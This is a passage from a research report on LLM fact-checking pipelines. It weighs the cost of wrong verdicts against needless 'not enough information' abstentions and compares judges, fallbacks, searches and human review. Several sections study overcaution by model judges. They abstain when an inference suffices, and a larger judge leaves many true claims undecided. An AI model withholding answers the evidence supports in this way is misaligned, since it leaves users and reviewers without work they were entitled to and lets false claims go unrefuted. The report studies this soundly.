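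The net loss came entirely from the 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, where correct verdicts dropped from 71 to 65. On the claims written from Wikipedia, the rules added one correct verdict. For AVeriTeC alone, the break-even penalty is 0.60.

With numbers this small, a split of ten to five could be due to chance. The pattern was stronger when the pipeline had to search full collections of Wikipedia passages and archived web pages. The rules cancelled 37 verdicts there, of which 20 had been correct and six became correct, and the break-even cost fell to 0.55. On AVeriTeC the split was 14 to one, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the researchers had used all these claims while developing the system, so the rates may differ on new ones.

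### Repairing a verdict instead of cancelling it

In the Labor Day case from the opening section, the judge reasoned correctly that the claim was refuted but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Stance alignment detected the contradiction but could only abstain.

The same thing happened with four other claims. In all five, the judge had marked the passages as refuting the claim, and the claim was false. Taking the verdict from the passage markings would have given the right answer every time. The contradiction was a reason to doubt the verdict field, but the rest of the reply still contained the answer.

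Pavlíček and colleagues then gave ten judges from eight model families the same evidence and found 27 such contradictions across eight of the judges. The passage markings gave the correct label in 19 of these contradictions, including all 14 from the three Qwen models but only five of the 13 from the other models.

Following the markings in all 27 cases would produce eight wrong verdicts. Abstaining would do as much damage as 19*c* to 27*c* wrong verdicts, depending on how many of the other eight claims really lacked evidence. Repair is therefore clearly better when *c* is above about 0.42 and clearly worse when it is below about 0.30. For the non-Qwen models, abstaining is better unless *c* exceeds a threshold of at least 0.62. A developer would have to test a repair rule on the model that will use it.

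The same goes for the cancelling rules. Across all ten judges, they removed 57 correct verdicts and produced 22 right answers, but the net effect on individual judges ranged from a gain of four to a loss of 15. The judge with the largest loss often gave "supported" verdicts while reporting that the evidence covered too little of the claim, so the coverage rule cancelled 15 of them.

### Judges that ask for too much

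Most needless abstentions in that comparison came from the judges themselves. Of 215 claims whose correct label was "supported" or "refuted", the ten judges left between 17 and 82 undecided. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model left 17, while the 27-billion and 122-billion-parameter Qwen models left 37 and 28. In this part of the study, nobody checked whether each set of passages was sufficient, so some of the abstentions may have been reasonable.

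The main experiment shows more clearly why judges abstain, because the researchers could confirm that the judge had received all of the annotators' evidence. They examined the 15 claims on which it still abstained. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, but the judge did not conclude that it wasn't a horror film. It did not reject four claims that the evidence traced to satirical or fabricated sources, because the passages didn't discuss the events themselves. In another case, it did not do the division needed to check a percentage. An AI model proposed these categories of abstention and no person independently validated them, but the examples suggest that the judge required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference.

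Instructions can encourage this. The prompt in *LLMpedia* says not to treat silence as refutation. It allows "supported" if a claim follows directly from the evidence, but "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it. Read literally, that sets a higher standard for rejecting a claim than for accepting one.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* measures what a stricter judge gains and loses. For each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, it gave every system the same mix of the annotators' questions and answers and items written for other claims. The 9B Qwen judge was right on 186 claims and the 27B one on 156. The 27B judge was right more often when it chose a verdict other than "not enough information", 81% of the time compared with 75%, but it chose one on only 146 claims, compared with 203 for the 9B judge.

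One claim was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim and called the missing names a minor gap. The 27B judge said it could not fully verify the claim. The instructions required evidence for the whole claim, so the 27B judge arguably followed them better. The researchers had developed those instructions with the 9B model, and different wording might have narrowed the difference between the two judges.

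With the costs defined earlier, the published counts give these totals. The table leaves out failed runs, of which no system had more than four, and also includes two systems described in the next part:

| System | Wrong verdicts | Needless abstentions | Total cost, *c* = 0.25 | Total cost, *c* = 0.5 | Total cost, *c* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 50 | 60 | 65 | 80 | 95 |
| 27B judge | 28 | 113 | 56 | 85 | 113 |
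| Multi-role procedure | 36 | 98 | 61 | 85 | 110 |
| Vote of five 9B judgements | 49 | 55 | 63 | 77 | 90 |

The 27B judge gave 22 fewer wrong verdicts than the 9B judge but abstained 53 more times. It is therefore the better judge only if an abstention does less than 22/53 ≈ 0.42 times as much damage as a wrong verdict. If an abstention does half as much damage, the 9B judge is slightly better.

The gap between the two judges also depends on the mix of true and false claims. They did about equally well on false claims, recognising 74 and 73 of 105. Nearly all the difference came from true claims, where the 9B judge was right on 72 and the 27B judge on 44. Two-thirds of the claims in the first study's AVeriTeC sample were false. With that mix, the same rates would give accuracies of about 67% and 61%, a gap of six points instead of ten.

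### Passing the case to a second model

The cost of an abstention depends on who deals with the case next. One option is another model.

The multi-role procedure in the table has one role propose quotations that bear on the claim and another look for counter-evidence. A program checks that each quotation appears in the evidence. An auditor judges what each quotation establishes without knowing which side it was meant to help, and the program derives the verdict from what the auditor accepts.

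With the 9B model in every role, this procedure reached a verdict on 166 claims and was right on 78% of them. It abstained on 132, and counting those abstentions as "not enough information" raised its number of correct answers to only 164. Some abstentions were avoidable. For a claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence gave figures of 8% to 11%. With the 27B model in every role, the auditor confirmed that these figures refuted the claim, but a rule rejected the comparison because the claim didn't state a year.

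The plain 9B judge had been right on 63 of those 132 claims. Using its verdict whenever the procedure could not decide raised the total from 164 to 195. Compared with the judge alone, the procedure corrected 16 mistakes and overturned 7 correct verdicts, a net gain of 9.

A vote of five judgements by the same 9B model, each with the passages in a different order, reached 196 with a similar amount of computation. The fallback therefore improved the cautious procedure but did not make it better than simple repetition. The procedure does leave quotations that someone can inspect, but the researchers did not assess whether they justified the verdicts.

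A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes, and choosing one from a different developer doesn't guarantee that. The 27B Qwen judge and a Gemma judge of similar size both failed on 124 claims, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The 27B judge improved most when a procedure used the more decisive 9B model as an auditor. This raised the total to 186, the same as the 9B judge had reached alone.

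Systems that abstain often can still decide when they shouldn't. In the test described earlier, which had no relevant evidence, two versions of the procedure gave definite verdicts on 8% and 13% of the claims, compared with 7% and 14% for the two Qwen judges. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the evidence included an unrelated remark about "a prank website called React 365", which the 9B auditor accepted as a refutation. The quotation was genuine, so the program's check could not catch the mistake.

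*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) points to the same problem in a search-based system. It tested whether models answered "not enough information" when the search had failed to return the matching fact-check. Accuracy was high, but mainly because most searches had succeeded. Precision and recall for abstentions were low throughout, so a developer could not rely on abstentions to signal a failed search.

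### Searching again

Searching more in response to "not enough information" can help only if evidence is missing. In the first study's test with small collections, missing evidence was almost never the reason for a needless abstention.

The full collections, with about 21 million Wikipedia passages and 55 million passages from archived web pages, were a fairer test. On them, the pipeline's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset. For 19 Wikipedia claims, the collection contained the complete evidence, but a single search didn't find all of it. Two methods that let the model generate follow-up questions completed the evidence for at most three more claims per dataset. An agent that chose its own searches made eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. Its accuracy was higher than the single search's on two datasets and lower on the third, but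 these differences could be due to chance. So could the result on 714 further Wikipedia claims, where the agent scored 1.5 points below the single search.

These results come from one small model, and a stronger one might plan its searches better. A simple follow-up method did gain one to four points in a later, more controlled run.

The judge also abstained less often with the larger collections. It correctly answered "not enough information" on 49 of 65 Wikipedia claims with the small collections but on only 14 with the full ones, where nearly all its other answers were definite verdicts. The researchers didn't check those verdicts, so some may have had real support that the annotators missed. But more material on a topic can evidently lead the judge to give a verdict instead of abstaining, even when the material doesn't settle the claim.

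### Passing the case to a person

If a person resolves every undecided claim correctly, the choice of judge depends on how bad a review is compared with a wrong verdict. Reviewers would receive all the abstentions, 93 from the 9B judge and 151 from the 27B judge, including those on claims that really lack evidence. The more cautious 27B judge is better as long as a review counts as less than 22/58 ≈ 0.38 of a wrong verdict. If reviewers are wrong a fifth of the time, the limit drops to about 0.18.

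The amount of work left to people may be the tighter limit. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built a system that looks for animals in wildlife photographs and passes uncertain ones to people. They capped the share it could pass on at 1%, to reflect how much human effort was acceptable. The 27B judge would pass half of its claims to people.

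*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the time involved. In the study, 208 people each assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents supplied. The session took about 30 minutes, including instructions and a questionnaire, so each claim took less than four minutes on average. At four minutes each, a reviewer would need ten hours for the 27B judge's abstentions and six for the 9B judge's. Finding the evidence as well would take much longer.

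For each claim, the participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used the verdict 63% of the time when the system stated high certainty and 47% when it stated low certainty. Whether the verdict was right made a bigger difference, as they used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. They named the evidence as a basis for their decision more often than anything else, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. An undecided case should therefore reach a reviewer with its evidence attached.

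People also respond to an AI system's abstention differently than they would to having no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and an AI model gave a separate prediction for each condition. Where the AI was wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without seeing any predictions and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong one. Replacing the wrong prediction with the message "the model defers to you" recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then failed to give needed treatments more often than they had without AI.

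One possible explanation is that they took the deferral as a weak sign that the condition was absent. If fact-checkers reacted the same way, they might miss more false claims when the system abstained. The experiment also favored the AI, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

The message that accompanies an abstention can help the reviewer. Bondi and colleagues showed people photographs on which their system had deferred, and varied the message. Telling people that the system had deferred, but not what it would have predicted, significantly improved their accuracy. For a sub-claim, that would mean giving the reviewer the evidence and saying that the verifier abstained, but withholding its best guess.

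### What readers make of "unsure"

Some systems show the undecided verdict directly to the public. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which had labelled the headlines as follows:

| | Labelled true | Labelled false | Unsure |
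|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

When the model was unsure about a false headline, the share of people who believed the headline rose by 9 percentage points, and the share willing to pass it on rose by 10. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 13 points. So an "unsure" on a false headline shifted belief in the wrong direction about 70% as much as an error on a true one. That ratio is only suggestive, because it compares different headlines and is based on only two false ones.

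The readers had some reason to react as they did. The model was much better at recognising false headlines than true ones, and 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. In this set, "unsure" was therefore evidence that a headline was true. A current model would probably leave fewer true headlines undecided, which would change what readers should infer from "unsure".

### When nobody follows up

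If nobody reviews an undecided claim, it stays as it was. This may do little harm if the claim is true, but if it is false and the platform acts only on refutations, abstaining has much the same effect as accepting it.

In the first study's test with small collections, the pipeline answered "not enough information" on 30 AVeriTeC claims, and that label was correct for six. Nineteen of the others were false, so a platform that left undecided posts alone would have missed 29% of the 66 false claims because of abstention. Chow's rule can account for this if the penalty for abstaining is higher for parts that are probably false, but not if every abstention has the same penalty.

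Missed refutations are a safety problem wherever a pipeline is supposed to stop false or harmful material. An adversary who can't get a false claim accepted may still benefit if the verifier leaves it undecided, and so may try to provoke abstention. About a third of the claims in the first study came from FEVER 2.0, a dataset that includes claims written to fool fact-checking systems. But neither study planted misleading text in the evidence, so their abstention rates don't show how a verifier would respond to that kind of attack.

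Developers can at least measure abstention separately for true and false claims. Overall coverage would not reveal the problem, and neither would the error rate among answered cases, because it improves when a verifier abstains on false claims it would otherwise have accepted. A high abstention rate also doesn't guarantee that a verifier will recognise false claims. The graph network in the rumour experiment abstained often and still recognised almost none of the false parts.
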